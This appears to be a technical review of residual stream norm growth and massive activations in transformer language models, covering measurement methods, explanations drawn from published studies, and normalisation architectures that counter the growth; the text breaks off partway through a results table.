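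The bound is exact only for a write that points the same way as the stream. For any other direction, the required size follows from the identity for $\|h + w\|^2$. Let $r$ be the ratio $\|w\| / \|h\|$ and $c$ the cosine similarity between the write and the stream. Then

$$g^2 = 1 + r^2 + 2rc, \qquad r = -c + \sqrt{c^2 + g^2 - 1}$$

The table applies this formula to $g = 1.045$. It also shows the angle through which each write turns the stream.

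| Cosine between write and stream | Write as a share of the stream's norm | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 0° |
| 0.5 | 8.5% | 4° |
| 0.2 | 16% | 9° |
| 0 | 30% | 17° |
| −0.2 | 56% | 32° |

Each of the five writes lengthens the stream by 4.5%, but the last is more than twelve times as long as the first. The change in norm across a layer is therefore only a lower limit on the size of what the layer writes. If a layer's two blocks each write at right angles to the stream and contribute equally to this 4.5% growth, each write must be about 21% of the stream's norm.

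Heimersheim and Turner compared the measured norm growth in GPT-2 XL with the growth they would expect if each write were uncorrelated with the stream. Uncorrelated writes of the sizes they measured would have produced far too little growth, so the writes must point partly in the stream's direction. They did not measure the cosine between the writes and the stream.

The shape of the curve also depends on how the sizes of the writes change with depth. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, work out a simple case in which the embedding has norm 1 and every layer adds a write of norm 1 at right angles to the stream. After $l$ layers the norm is $\sqrt{1 + l}$, and layer $l$ multiplies it by

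$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{l}}$$

This factor falls from 1.095 at layer 5 to 1.012 at layer 41, so the curve flattens on a logarithmic scale. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same square-root law for writes in independent random directions. If the equal writes all pointed along the stream instead, the norm would grow linearly, and the percentage added per layer would still shrink with depth. GPT-2 XL's norm can grow by a constant 4.5% per layer only if later layers write longer vectors or point them more closely along the stream. Heimersheim and Turner found that later layers do write longer vectors. The norms of the attention and MLP writes both grew roughly exponentially, although the growth of the attention writes tailed off at around layer 30.

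### The relative size of writes at each depth

Csordás and colleagues used ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, to measure the ratio of write norm to stream norm for each block and each whole layer of Llama 3.1 70B.

The residual stream's norm grew quickly with depth, and the norms of the writes to it grew more slowly. The ratio of write norm to stream norm stayed fairly high through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and stayed low until it rose again in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention writes.

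The cosine similarity between writes and the residual stream changed at about the same depth. It was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few, and negative for most of the remaining first half. Around the middle, it switched abruptly to positive. Csordás and colleagues interpret this as the model mostly erasing features before the switch and strengthening existing ones after it.

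A small vector written at a positive cosine to the residual stream can lengthen the stream more than a large one written at a negative cosine. As a hypothetical example, suppose an early layer writes a vector with 30% of the stream's norm at a cosine of −0.1, and a late layer writes one with 10% of the norm at a cosine of 0.2. The early layer lengthens the stream by 1.5% and turns it by 17 degrees, while the late layer lengthens it by 2.5% and turns it by 5.5 degrees. The norm can therefore keep growing in the half of the network where each layer changes the stream's direction least.

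A layer with a low ratio can still be important. Csordás and colleagues skipped layers one at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier one, but it had much less effect on the computations of later layers and on predictions for future tokens.

The pattern was similar in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. In Qwen 3 8B and 14B, the ratio stayed steadier in later layers, especially in the 14B model. Qwen 3 32B was an exception, with smaller relative writes in its early layers than in its late ones. All these measurements used maths problems, and a different kind of text could change the curves.

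### Norm curves of newer models

In measurements from 2025 and 2026, the norm of the residual stream tends to grow with depth, but the growth rate varies by model. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports the mean norm at five layers of three models. It grew 3.1-fold in GPT-J (an older EleutherAI model), 3.7-fold in Pythia and 8.8-fold in Llama. Although Llama's norm grew fastest, it was the smallest at all five layers, where the norms in GPT-J and Pythia were 4.8 to 20.1 times as large. A raw norm is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model and the layer.

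Growth can also be uneven across layers. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) measured the stream in Qwen3 models from 1.7B to 32B parameters while they wrote out their reasoning before an answer. The norm stayed fairly stable for the first three-quarters of the layers and rose sharply in roughly the last quarter. An average growth rate would hide this pattern. For example, if the norm in a 36-layer model is flat for 27 layers and then quadruples over the last nine, it grows about 17% per layer in those nine, but the average over all 36 layers is 3.9%, close to the figure for GPT-2 XL.

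The first and last layers often change the residual stream more than the middle layers do. According to *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), they change its norm a lot and turn it by close to 90 degrees, while the middle layers change it little. To turn the stream through an angle $\varphi$, a layer's write needs a norm of at least $\sin\varphi$ times the stream's, so a turn of nearly 90 degrees takes a write about as long as the stream or longer. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) tested a range of open models on 100 passages from LAMBADA, a test of next-word prediction, and found that the last layer tends to move the stream further than the middle layers do. Both results are consistent with steady growth in the middle layers, because an increase of a few percent looks flat on a plot that also includes these jumps.

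Norms also change during training, so a norm curve describes one checkpoint of a model. Franke and colleagues tracked the norm of the stream entering each layer of a 0.5-billion-parameter GPT-style model as it trained on 10 billion tokens, and found that deeper layers came to receive streams with larger norms.

### How to measure a norm curve

A norm curve should state where in each layer the norm was measured, called the hook point. The usual choices are before the layer, between its attention and feed-forward blocks, or after the layer. Comparing the stream before layer 10 in one model with the stream after layer 10 in another introduces an error of a whole layer of growth. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* reports measuring the stream after the full layer, with padding on the left. That point exists in all three of its models, whereas GPT-J and Pythia have no midpoint because their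 attention and feed-forward blocks run in parallel.

In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the final entry in the list of hidden states that a Llama-style model returns has usually passed through the final normalisation. Its norm depends on $\sqrt{d}$ and the learned gain, so the stream can appear to shrink or jump at the end. A hook on the last layer itself gives the unnormalised stream.

The next step is to compute the norm separately for each token, excluding padding with the attention mask, which marks the positions that hold real text. With left padding, position 0 of a shorter text is a padding token, so dropping position 0 does not remove the first real token, which should have its own curve. Later tokens can also carry massive activations, so it is worth listing every token whose norm is, for example, more than ten times the median at its layer.

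Once the first token is excluded, the median norm of the remaining tokens is a safer summary than the mean, which a single token with a large norm can distort. The size of the distortion depends on the length of the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, including the first token could raise the mean norm of a 512-token text by about 60%, but make that of a ten-token prompt about 32 times as large. Two researchers using prompts of different lengths would then get different curves from the same model.

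The first token can also distort measurements of the residual stream other than norms. Gahtan and colleagues averaged the token vectors of each passage and used the averages to compute a score for how much the stream changes across depth. They compared this score with a reference, the score expected if all layers wrote equally varied, unrelated updates. Gemma 3 12B was the only one of the 16 models to score above the reference, by 17%. When they scaled each token's vector to length one before averaging, its score fell to 34% below the reference. For Llama 3.1 8B, using only the second token instead of the average moved the score from 24% below the reference to 41% below.

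Once the unusual tokens are removed, the spread of norms within a layer can be small. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) examined seven Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 40 prompts each. In most of them, the standard deviation of the norm within a layer was around 3% of its mean. The paper attributes this to normalisation at layer boundaries, but in a pre-norm model that step only rescales the copy each block reads, so it cannot be the direct cause. The spread was wider in Llama 70B, which the paper attributes to storing that model's weights in 4-bit precision. Interpreting a norm curve therefore requires knowing the model's precision as well as the texts used. Plotting the median with a band from the 10th to the 90th percentile shows whether the norms are this close together.

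The growth rate at a layer can be measured by dividing each token's norm after the layer by its norm before it and taking the median of these ratios. The median keeps a few tokens with very large norms from dominating the result. If the norm is plotted against layer on a logarithmic vertical axis, a constant growth rate appears as a straight line. Plotting the ratios also shows jumps at the first and last layers that a fitted line would smooth over.

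Some libraries modify a model in ways that can change its residual stream norms. Heimersheim and Turner used TransformerLens, a library for studying the internals of language models, which by default changes a model's weights when it loads them. One of these changes, `center_writing_weights`, subtracts the mean from the weights that write to the stream, so that the stream's coordinates average zero. This can lower the norm, but it doesn't affect the output of a LayerNorm model, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway. RMSNorm doesn't, so the same change would alter the output of a Llama-style model.

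Centring also lets Heimersheim and Turner switch between norm and standard deviation, because the norm of a centred vector in GPT-2 XL is always 40 times its standard deviation. Without centring, the norm can be more than 40 times the standard deviation.

Another rewrite, `fold_ln`, multiplies each LayerNorm's gain into the matrices that read its output. This changes the norms of those matrices but not the norm of the stream, so a plot of weight norms against depth can look different with and without it. Anyone using such a plot to explain a norm curve should say which version it shows.

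## Why norms grow, and architectures that prevent it

The norm of GPT-2 XL's residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer, although normalisation gives every block an input of the same length. To sustain this rate, later blocks must write longer vectors than earlier ones. An explanation of norm growth has to cover where these longer vectors come from and why training produces them.

### What writes of equal size would do

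Before training, all writes to the residual stream have about the same length. Csordás and colleagues note that this is because normalisation gives every block an input of the same length, and blocks with similar random weights then produce outputs of the same expected length. Over $L$ layers, writes of equal length make the norm grow like $\sqrt{L}$ if they are at right angles to the stream, as random vectors nearly are, and in proportion to $L$ if they all point along it.

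The table compares both cases with GPT-2 XL, taking the embedding to be as long as one write.

| Case | Growth at layer 6 | Growth at layer 41 | Total growth, layers 5 to 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal writes at right angles to the stream | 8.0% | 1.2% | 2.6-fold |
| Equal writes along the stream | 16.7% | 2.4% | 7-fold |
| GPT-2 XL, measured | about 4.5% | about 4.5% | 4.9-fold |

Writes of equal size at right angles to the stream would take until about layer 142 to match the growth that GPT-2 XL reaches by layer 41. Equal writes along the stream would overshoot that growth, so some angle in between would match the total. But no fixed angle matches the shape of the curve, because equal writes add a smaller and smaller percentage as the stream lengthens. The mismatch is larger in some newer models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth of about 33% per layer over a range of layers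 in Qwen3-8B, and equal writes at right angles could produce that much only at the first layer.

### Writes that point along the stream

Each block reads the stream, so its output often resembles its input. Figliolia and Millidge first tried an architecture that multiplied each write by the current norm of the stream, so that later writes would keep their relative size. Early in training, the blocks' outputs had a large component along the stream, so each layer multiplied the stream's norm by a factor greater than one. These factors compounded, and gradients in late layers could become many orders of magnitude larger than those in early layers.

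An ordinary pre-norm model doesn't scale its writes by the norm of the residual stream, so alignment alone gives it only linear norm growth. Exponential growth also requires the writes to increase in norm with depth, as they do in GPT-2 XL.

Alignment also doesn't explain the growth at some depths. In most of the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, the writes point partly against the stream, but the norm still grows because a long enough write lengthens the stream even when the cosine between them is negative.

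### Outweighing old content instead of cancelling it

Heimersheim and Turner suggest that growth gives the model an easy way to get rid of old information. To delete a vector from the stream, a block must write its exact negative, but normalisation removes the vector's length, which the block needs to compute that negative.

Suppose a model has width 4,096, so that normalised streams have norm 64. One token's stream has norm 128 and contains a feature with coefficient 10. A block reads this coefficient as 5 and must write −10 to erase the feature, so training can give it a weight of −2. If another token's stream points in the same direction but has norm 160, the feature's coefficient is 12.5. The block still reads 5 and writes −10, which leaves 2.5, or 20% of the feature. If the norm is 96, the coefficient is 7.5 and the same write leaves −2.5.

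How serious this is depends on how much the norm varies among residual streams with similar directions. Figliolia and Millidge sorted the streams in their own pre-norm models into 32,000 groups by direction. In an 18-layer model, the 10th percentile of the norms in a group was on average 0.72 times the group's mean, and the 90th percentile was 1.30 times the mean. A write sized to cancel a feature at the mean norm would overshoot by 38% at the 10th percentile and leave 23% of the feature at the 90th. But *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* found a spread of only about 3% in most of the open models it examined, so a block in one of those models could cancel a feature almost completely.

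A model can outweigh old features with larger new ones without computing the stream's length. If every layer writes vectors 4.5% longer than the previous layer's, any old write's share of the stream halves about every 16 layers. Heimersheim and Turner favour this explanation but call it a guess. They have much less evidence for why training would lead to this growth than for how the stream grows.

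Some observations fit the idea. The first token's stream is identical whenever a text starts with the same marker, so a block can learn to cancel part of it. This token's norm does fall towards the end of GPT-2 XL. But the negative cosines that Csordás and colleagues report suggest that blocks in Llama 3.1 70B also cancel much of the content at ordinary tokens.

Norms fall in some EleutherAI models, so pre-norm doesn't force the residual stream to grow. Heimersheim and Turner suggested that these models may predict the normalisation scale well enough to cancel old writes. The commenter who placed the drops in the last two layers suspected that they occur because these models use a different tokenizer and may adjust the stream just before the output matrix. By that reasoning the first layer should also look unusual, and the commenter acknowledged that it mostly didn't. Neither explanation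 has been tested directly.

### Evidence that the weights store the growth

Heimersheim and Turner considered two reasons why later blocks might write longer vectors. Later blocks could have larger weights, or some property of the normalised stream, such as the number of features in it, could increase with depth and make blocks produce larger outputs. For example, suppose two neurons each read one coordinate and both write in the same direction. The inputs $(2, 0)$ and $(1.41, 1.41)$ have the same norm, but the first produces a write of length 2 and the second a write of length 2.83.

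To separate the two possibilities, they looked for growth in the weights themselves. For each of GPT-2 XL's 25 attention heads per layer, they multiplied the matrix that produces values by the matrix that writes to the stream. They then computed the Frobenius norm of the product, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a matrix $W$ and an input $x$ whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1,

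$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Wx\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2$$

so the Frobenius norm gives the typical length of the output for a random normalised input. These norms grew roughly exponentially with depth, at about the same rate as the real attention writes.

Only the growth rate matched, not the absolute size. When Heimersheim and Turner fed random vectors through all the heads of a layer, the summed output had about five times the norm of the layer's real attention output. They suspected this was because real heads give much of their attention to the first token, whose contribution may be small, and because random vectors are a poor stand-in for real residual streams.

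One experiment gave the feed-forward blocks random inputs normalised to mean 0 and variance 1, so nothing about the inputs, including their norm, depended on depth. From layer 30 to layer 43, the outputs still grew exponentially, at the same rate as the blocks' outputs on real inputs. The growth in these layers must therefore come at least partly from the weights.

Two gaps remain in the feed-forward evidence. Random inputs activated about four times as many neurons as real inputs and produced outputs with much larger norms. Heimersheim and Turner also plotted the norms of the feed-forward weights and biases separately, and none grew at the expected rate. Instead, the fraction of active neurons rose exponentially from layer 5 to about layer 20 for both random and real inputs.

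A simple calculation shows how this fraction can rise without any weight norm rising. A neuron with input weights $w$ and bias $b$ is active when $w \cdot x + b > 0$. For a random normalised input, the chance of this is

$$P(\text{active}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\|w\|}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\|w\| = 1$, raising the bias from −2 to −1 lifts the chance from 2.3% to 15.9%, although the bias has become smaller in size. The longer writes may depend on such combinations of weights. The rise in active neurons also stops at about layer 20, ten layers before the stretch where random inputs reproduced the growth rate, so it can't explain the whole curve.

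### The learned gain and weight decay

Most language models train with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. This should discourage larger weights in later layers, yet the norm also grew in OPT models, which trained with a weight decay of 0.1. The learned gain could grow instead, because training code often exempts it from weight decay, and doubling it has the same effect on a block as doubling every weight that multiplies its output. Franke and colleagues therefore consider the gain the likely source of the large writes in deep layers. Heimersheim and Turner folded the gain into the weights before measuring them, so their measurements can't separate growth in the gain from growth in the weights.

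In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) examined the gains of 16 open models from nine families. In Llama 2 7B, the average gain before the feed-forward blocks rises almost steadily with depth, and about 99% of the gain coordinates follow nearly the same curve. Several other models show a similar pattern, but Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 7B do not. In the pre-norm models, the gains before the attention blocks have no clear trend. Growing gains could therefore help explain the longer feed-forward writes, but they are a weaker explanation for the attention writes.

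The exemption from weight decay isn't necessary for this pattern. Srivastava and Kanan trained a 1.3-billion-parameter pre-norm model without any weight decay, and its input gains still roughly doubled from the first to the last of its 24 layers. The increase is only about 3% per layer, but the model's feed-forward blocks multiply two projections of the input, so doubling the gain can make their output up to four times as large.

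Weight norms are also easy to misread when the gain is exempt from weight decay. Decay can shrink a matrix while the gain grows to compensate, which leaves the block's output unchanged, but the block would appear to have weakened in a plot of matrix norms alone.

### How far back the blocks read

If norm growth reduces the influence of old writes, removing them should do little harm. An informal experiment on GPT-2 XL tested this by giving each block only the writes of the most recent $k$ layers. The smallest $k$ that leaves the model's behaviour about the same is its effective layer horizon. With very small $k$, the loss was nearly 9, compared with 3.14 for the intact model. The loss fell smoothly as $k$ increased, most steeply between $k = 10$ and $k = 25$.

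This is roughly what gradual fading predicts. At 4.5% growth per layer, a write's share of the stream falls to 64% of its initial value after 10 layers and to 33% after 25. The writes from 10 to 25 layers back are therefore relatively smaller but still matter, and the curve has no sharp cutoff.

Old writes may matter more than this experiment suggests. A horizon of 25 doesn't change the input of any of the first 25 layers, so part of the recovery at large $k$ occurs because the restriction applies to fewer layers. Enforcing horizons of up to 20 only from layer 20 onwards would remove this effect but would not test earlier layers. Shortening the stream also removes the large-norm writes that early layers make at the first token, so some of the loss at small $k$ may come from disturbing that token. The same experiment on GPT-2 Small showed no clear horizon, perhaps because the model has only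 12 layers.

Csordás and colleagues ran a more targeted test on Llama 3.1 70B. They subtracted one layer's write from the input of each later layer in turn, without letting the change affect the layers in between, and measured how much the later layer's write changed. The strong effects occurred between scattered pairs of layers, some of them not close together. A later layer can thus depend on a specific earlier write even when that write is a small share of the stream.

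### LayerNorm Scaling

As the stream grows, later layers can become less useful, a problem Sun et al. (2025) named in the title of *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) tested this by training pre-norm models that differed only in depth, from 12 to 32 layers. The variance of the stream at the last layer rose with the number of layers. Layers in the deeper models were also less effective and more redundant, and the paper argues that the last layers of very deep models pass their input through almost unchanged.

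The remedy in *The Curse of Depth* is LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of each block in layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{l}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_i)\right)$$

If each write shrinks by the same factor as its input and all writes are at right angles, the squared norm after $l$ layers is $1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{l}$. This sum grows like the logarithm of $l$, so after 41 layers the norm is 2.3 instead of 6.5. Sun et al. report better pre-training results than plain pre-norm for models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters, and the advantage carried over to fine-tuning. The method adds almost no computation, because it only multiplies by a constant. It works less well with scaled initialisation, the common practice of starting some weights smaller in deeper models, so Sun et al. recommend leaving that out.

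They attribute the gains to larger contributions from deep layers, but the simple model above doesn't support this. Layer 41's write has 15.6% of the stream's norm without scaling and only 6.8% with it, because scaling shrinks the write more than the stream. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) also found that LayerNorm Scaling had no discernible advantage over the baseline on three diagnostics of depth use in trained models, and that it concentrated computation in earlier layers. Models that gained layers during training did use their depth more.

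Training can also partly undo the scaling. In Srivastava and Kanan's 24-layer model, the prescribed factor falls to 0.20 at the last layer. But the learned gains grew, so the combined factor at the attention blocks never fell below about 0.75 of its value at the first layer. The norm of the final residual stream was still about half that in plain pre-norm. LayerNorm Scaling can lower the loss, as the comparison below shows, but there is only weak evidence that it does so by making deep layers more useful.

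### Normalising the stream itself

Another approach keeps the stream at a fixed length throughout. nGPT, a design by Loshchilov and colleagues, normalises the block's output $w$ to length one, moves the stream part of the way towards it, and normalises the result:

$$h \leftarrow \mathrm{norm}\big(h + \alpha\,(w - h)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{norm}$ divides a vector by its length, and the learned vector $\alpha$ controls how far each coordinate moves. The normalisation eliminates norm growth, but the extra steps slow down training and inference.

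Franke and colleagues replaced the last normalisation with a factor that doesn't depend on the input. If $h$ and $w$ have length one and are at right angles, and $\alpha$ is a single number, the new stream has squared length

$$(1 - \alpha)^2 + \alpha^2 = 1 - 2\alpha + 2\alpha^2$$

so dividing by the square root of this expression restores length one. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the length before correction is 0.906. In high dimensions, vector lengths cluster tightly around their expected values, and one fixed factor can therefore serve nearly every token.

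The factor is only approximate when writes point along the stream. At a cosine of 0.5, the length before correction is 0.954, and dividing by 0.906 gives 1.053, a 5% increase in one step. This may partly explain why the norm still grew slightly in anGPT, although much less than in a standard GPT.

anGPT also limits the length of each neuron's input weights, and it needs neither weight decay nor a learning-rate warm-up. Franke and colleagues report up to 40% faster convergence than a standard GPT with normalised queries and keys, for less than 3% more time per training step. As models grew, anGPT improved at a similar rate to the standard design, so its advantage did not widen with scale. Some normalisation also proved necessary. Training became unstable when they removed all of it, and anGPT still normalises the output of every block.

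### Normalising each write

*Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a large language model, trained on Huawei's Ascend chips, that uses a version of the sandwich design. The model normalises each block's output as well as its input because the varying size of block outputs in pre-norm models can destabilise training. The gains after the output normalisation start at smaller values in deeper networks, which keeps the residual stream's norm small at the beginning of training.

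The output normalisation doesn't keep the writes at a fixed size, because the gain after it can grow. In Srivastava and Kanan's 1.3-billion-parameter sandwich model, these gains had reached up to about three times the first layer's value by the last layer. They also rise almost steadily with depth in the released models Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B. Figliolia and Millidge argue that this is an inefficient way for later layers to increase their influence, because each increase in the gain also increases the norm of the stream, whose direction later layers must then change. Srivastava and Kanan estimate that the extra normalisation steps add less than 0.02% to the computation of a model of width 2,048.

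### Norm-agnostic residual networks

Figliolia and Millidge's own remedy, from 2026, is the norm-agnostic residual network, or NAG. It stores the stream's direction and its length separately, and blocks read and change only the direction. Each block's output goes through four steps before it joins the stream:

1. Subtract the mean of its coordinates.
2. Remove its component along the stream, so that it can only turn the stream.
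3. Rescale it to norm $\sqrt{d}$, the same length as the stored direction.
4. Multiply it by $\alpha m$, where $\alpha$ is a learned number for the block and $m$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the stream's direction.

The model then adds the result to the stored direction and divides by $\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2 m^2}$ to restore unit length. It multiplies the stored length by the same factor, keeping that length as a logarithm and using it at the end to scale the logits. Each block turns the stream by an angle of $\arctan(\alpha m)$, regardless of the stream's length.

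The stored length can still grow exponentially, but this growth no longer weakens later writes. Figliolia and Millidge found that after training, the average of $\alpha m$ was about the same at every layer, so the length grows by a constant factor per layer, as it does in GPT-2 XL. In an 18-layer model, the norm was still about 120 times smaller than in the pre-norm baseline.

The NAG experiments used pairs of models with 18 to 40 layers, trained on 50 billion tokens. The deeper models were narrower to keep the number of parameters fixed. NAG had lower training loss than the baseline at every depth, and the advantage was largest in the deepest models. At 22 layers, its loss was 2.337, compared with 2.355 for the baseline. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, NAG raised accuracy from 50.8% to 51.7% at 18 layers and from 51.5% to 53.4% at 40 layers. Results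 on the other benchmarks were mixed. At 40 layers, for example, accuracy on the BoolQ reading test fell from 58.7% to 57.1%.

The number $m$ comes from comparing the stream with 32 learned directions, which adds about $32d$ parameters per block. The other steps need only a few numbers per token, but they make the architecture more complicated than a plain sum. Before running a block, the model can calculate how far the block could turn the stream, and skip it if the turn would be small. Figliolia and Millidge compared runs with equal training compute, so the models that skipped blocks trained on more tokens. A model that skipped about 20% of its block computations reached almost the same loss as one that skipped none, 2.3884 compared with 2.3878.

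### Better training with a longer stream

Srivastava and Kanan dispute the idea that the residual stream's norm should stay small. Their method, LayerRoPE, replaces each layer's separate gains with gain vectors shared across layers, one for each place where a gain is applied. At layer $l$, counting from zero, the model multiplies the shared vector by $e^{a}(l+1)^{b}$ and rotates pairs of its coordinates by an angle that also depends on the layer. It learns $a$ and $b$ separately for block inputs and outputs. After training, the scaling factor for inputs fell with depth, while the factor for outputs grew 6- to 25-fold from the first layer to the last. The final stream had four times the variance of the pre-norm baseline, so its norm was about twice as large.

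The table compares their design with others. At 1.3 billion parameters, they estimated each method's best learning rate from sweeps on smaller models, and the accuracy is an average over seven benchmarks. At 6.7 billion parameters, all methods used the same learning rate and fewer training tokens.

| Design | Accuracy, 1.3B | Validation loss, 6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 48.0% | 2.545 |
| Post-norm | did not converge | 7.172 |
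| Sandwich | 51.6% | 2.514 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 50.9% | 2.464 |
| LayerRoPE | 52.6% | 2.377 |

Every remedy except post-norm beat plain pre-norm, and the one with the largest stream norm did best, so growth in itself is not what harms these models. LayerRoPE and NAG have opposite effects on the norm, but both keep late writes from becoming too small relative to it. The table's runs used no weight decay, which may favour LayerRoPE, because Figliolia and Millidge blame weight decay for keeping late writes too small in pre-norm models. LayerRoPE's developers also ran these experiments, on texts of only 256 tokens.

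The designs differed more in very deep networks. Srivastava and Kanan trained models of width 128 with 48 to 512 layers. Sandwich normalisation and LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, even with the best learning rate for each depth. At a shared learning rate, pre-norm stopped improving after 256 layers, while LayerRoPE kept improving almost steadily up to 512. These networks are far narrower than the language models in common use, and most are far deeper, so the gaps between designs in those models may be closer to those in the table.

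## Massive activations: where they appear and what removing them does

The first token's residual stream can be hundreds of times longer than the streams around it, and in many models one or two coordinates supply almost all of the extra length. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, named these values and proposed the test that later studies have used. (Mingjie Sun, who led this work, is a different researcher from the Sun of *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*.)

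The test applies to the hidden state after a layer, meaning the residual streams of all $T$ tokens together, which hold $T \times d$ numbers. Coordinate $i$ of token $t$ is a massive activation if

$$|h_{t,i}| > 100 \quad \text{and} \quad |h_{t,i}| \ge 1000 \cdot \mathrm{median}(|h|)$$

where the median runs over the whole hidden state. Sun and colleagues call this definition loose, and they also accept values at "around" 1,000 times the median. The first condition excludes models whose ordinary coordinates are so close to zero that a modest value would have a huge ratio. The second excludes models in which most coordinates are large.

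The table shows activation magnitudes measured in one hidden state each of Meta's LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B and Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x7B. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward networks.

| Model | Largest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 10th | Top 1% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 477 | 45.7 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
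| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 43.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,015 | 468 | 183 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B is more than 10,000 times the median. For a short sentence, each hidden state has about 40,000 activations, and at most four of them are massive.

### Fixed coordinates and a few tokens

Sun and colleagues ran 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens through each model to locate the massive activations. Within each model, they appear at the same coordinates for every text: 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B, 2100 and 4743 in LLaMA2-13B, and 2070 and 3398 in Mixtral. Mistral 7B also has them at coordinate 2070, so Sun and colleagues suggest that Mixtral may have started from Mistral 7B's weights.

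The tokens vary more between models, and Sun and colleagues sort them into three groups.

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| The first token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| The first token and the first full stop or line break | LLaMA2-7B and its chat version |
| The first token, delimiters such as full stops and commas, and words with little meaning such as "and", "from" and "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

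In LLaMA2-70B, some number tokens also carry them, for example in dates. In long texts, Mixtral's massive activations occur mostly near the beginning.

LLaMA2-7B's four values fit a pattern of two coordinates at two tokens. The largest value is 1.7 times the second, and the third is 1.7 times the fourth, as one would expect if the full stop carried a smaller copy of the first token's pair. The two largest values alone then give the first token a norm of about

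$$\sqrt{2622^2 + 1547^2} \approx 3{,}040$$

If an ordinary token's coordinates are normally distributed with a median magnitude of 0.2, its norm is about 19, so the first token's norm is roughly 160 times as large.

### Rise, plateau and fall

In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations appear in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and shrink in the last two layers. In LLaMA2-13B they appear at layer 4, and in LLaMA2-70B at layer 9. Because they appear so suddenly, Sun and colleagues conclude that gradual accumulation over many layers does not cause them. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces them to a few early feed-forward blocks. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a single coordinate of such a block's input controls whether they form.

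Massive activations stay nearly constant across the middle layers because each block adds its output to the residual stream, so a large value persists until a later block cancels it. The last blocks can learn to do this because the values barely change from text to text.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* lists the layer at which the jump occurs in ten models, including layer 2 in Mistral 7B, layer 4 in Qwen2.5 7B and layer 7 in Qwen3 8B. It gives layer 6 for Llama 3.1 8B, which is hard to reconcile with the measurement by Gahtan and colleagues, in which the first token's relative norm peaks at layer 2. The paper also reports that massive activations form again at the first token in the last two layers of Qwen3 4B, but does not explain why.

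### Massive activations are not outlier dimensions

Researchers who compress models had already described coordinates with unusually large values. In 2022, Dettmers and colleagues called a coordinate an outlier if its magnitude exceeds 6 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens, in more than 90 out of 100 sequences. Such an outlier is a coordinate with large values at many tokens, while a massive activation is a single value at one token.

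Sun and colleagues applied the 2022 definition of outlier dimensions to LLaMA2 and found 10 in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model. None of these dimensions carries massive activations.

This separation follows partly from the definition. In a text of 4,096 tokens, 6% is about 246 tokens, so a coordinate that is huge at two tokens and ordinary elsewhere cannot qualify as an outlier dimension. A coordinate could still be massive at the first token and moderately large at hundreds of others, but the test shows that these four coordinates do not fit that pattern. Dropping the first token and a few delimiters from an average over tokens removes massive activations but leaves outlier dimensions.

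Massive activations and outlier dimensions are easy to confuse when a study samples only some tokens. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, recorded the residual stream at chosen words in sentences and found values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. They described the large values as outlier dimensions. Sun and colleagues, however, did find massive activations in LLaMA3-8B. The results may differ because Llama's tokenizer puts a start token before every text and Qwen2.5's does not. The first word of a sentence is then the first token in Qwen2.5 but the second in Llama, where the massive activation would occur at the start token and so be absent from data recorded only at words.

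### Setting them to zero or to their mean

To test whether the models use their massive activations, Sun and colleagues edited the hidden state once, at the layer where these activations first appear, and let the rest of the computation run as normal. They set the activations to zero in one version and each to its average over 100 sequences in the other.

They measured the edited models' perplexity on WikiText, C4 (web text) and PG-19 (books). Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a model with a perplexity of 5 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. They also measured average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests.

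| Model and edit | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, original | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
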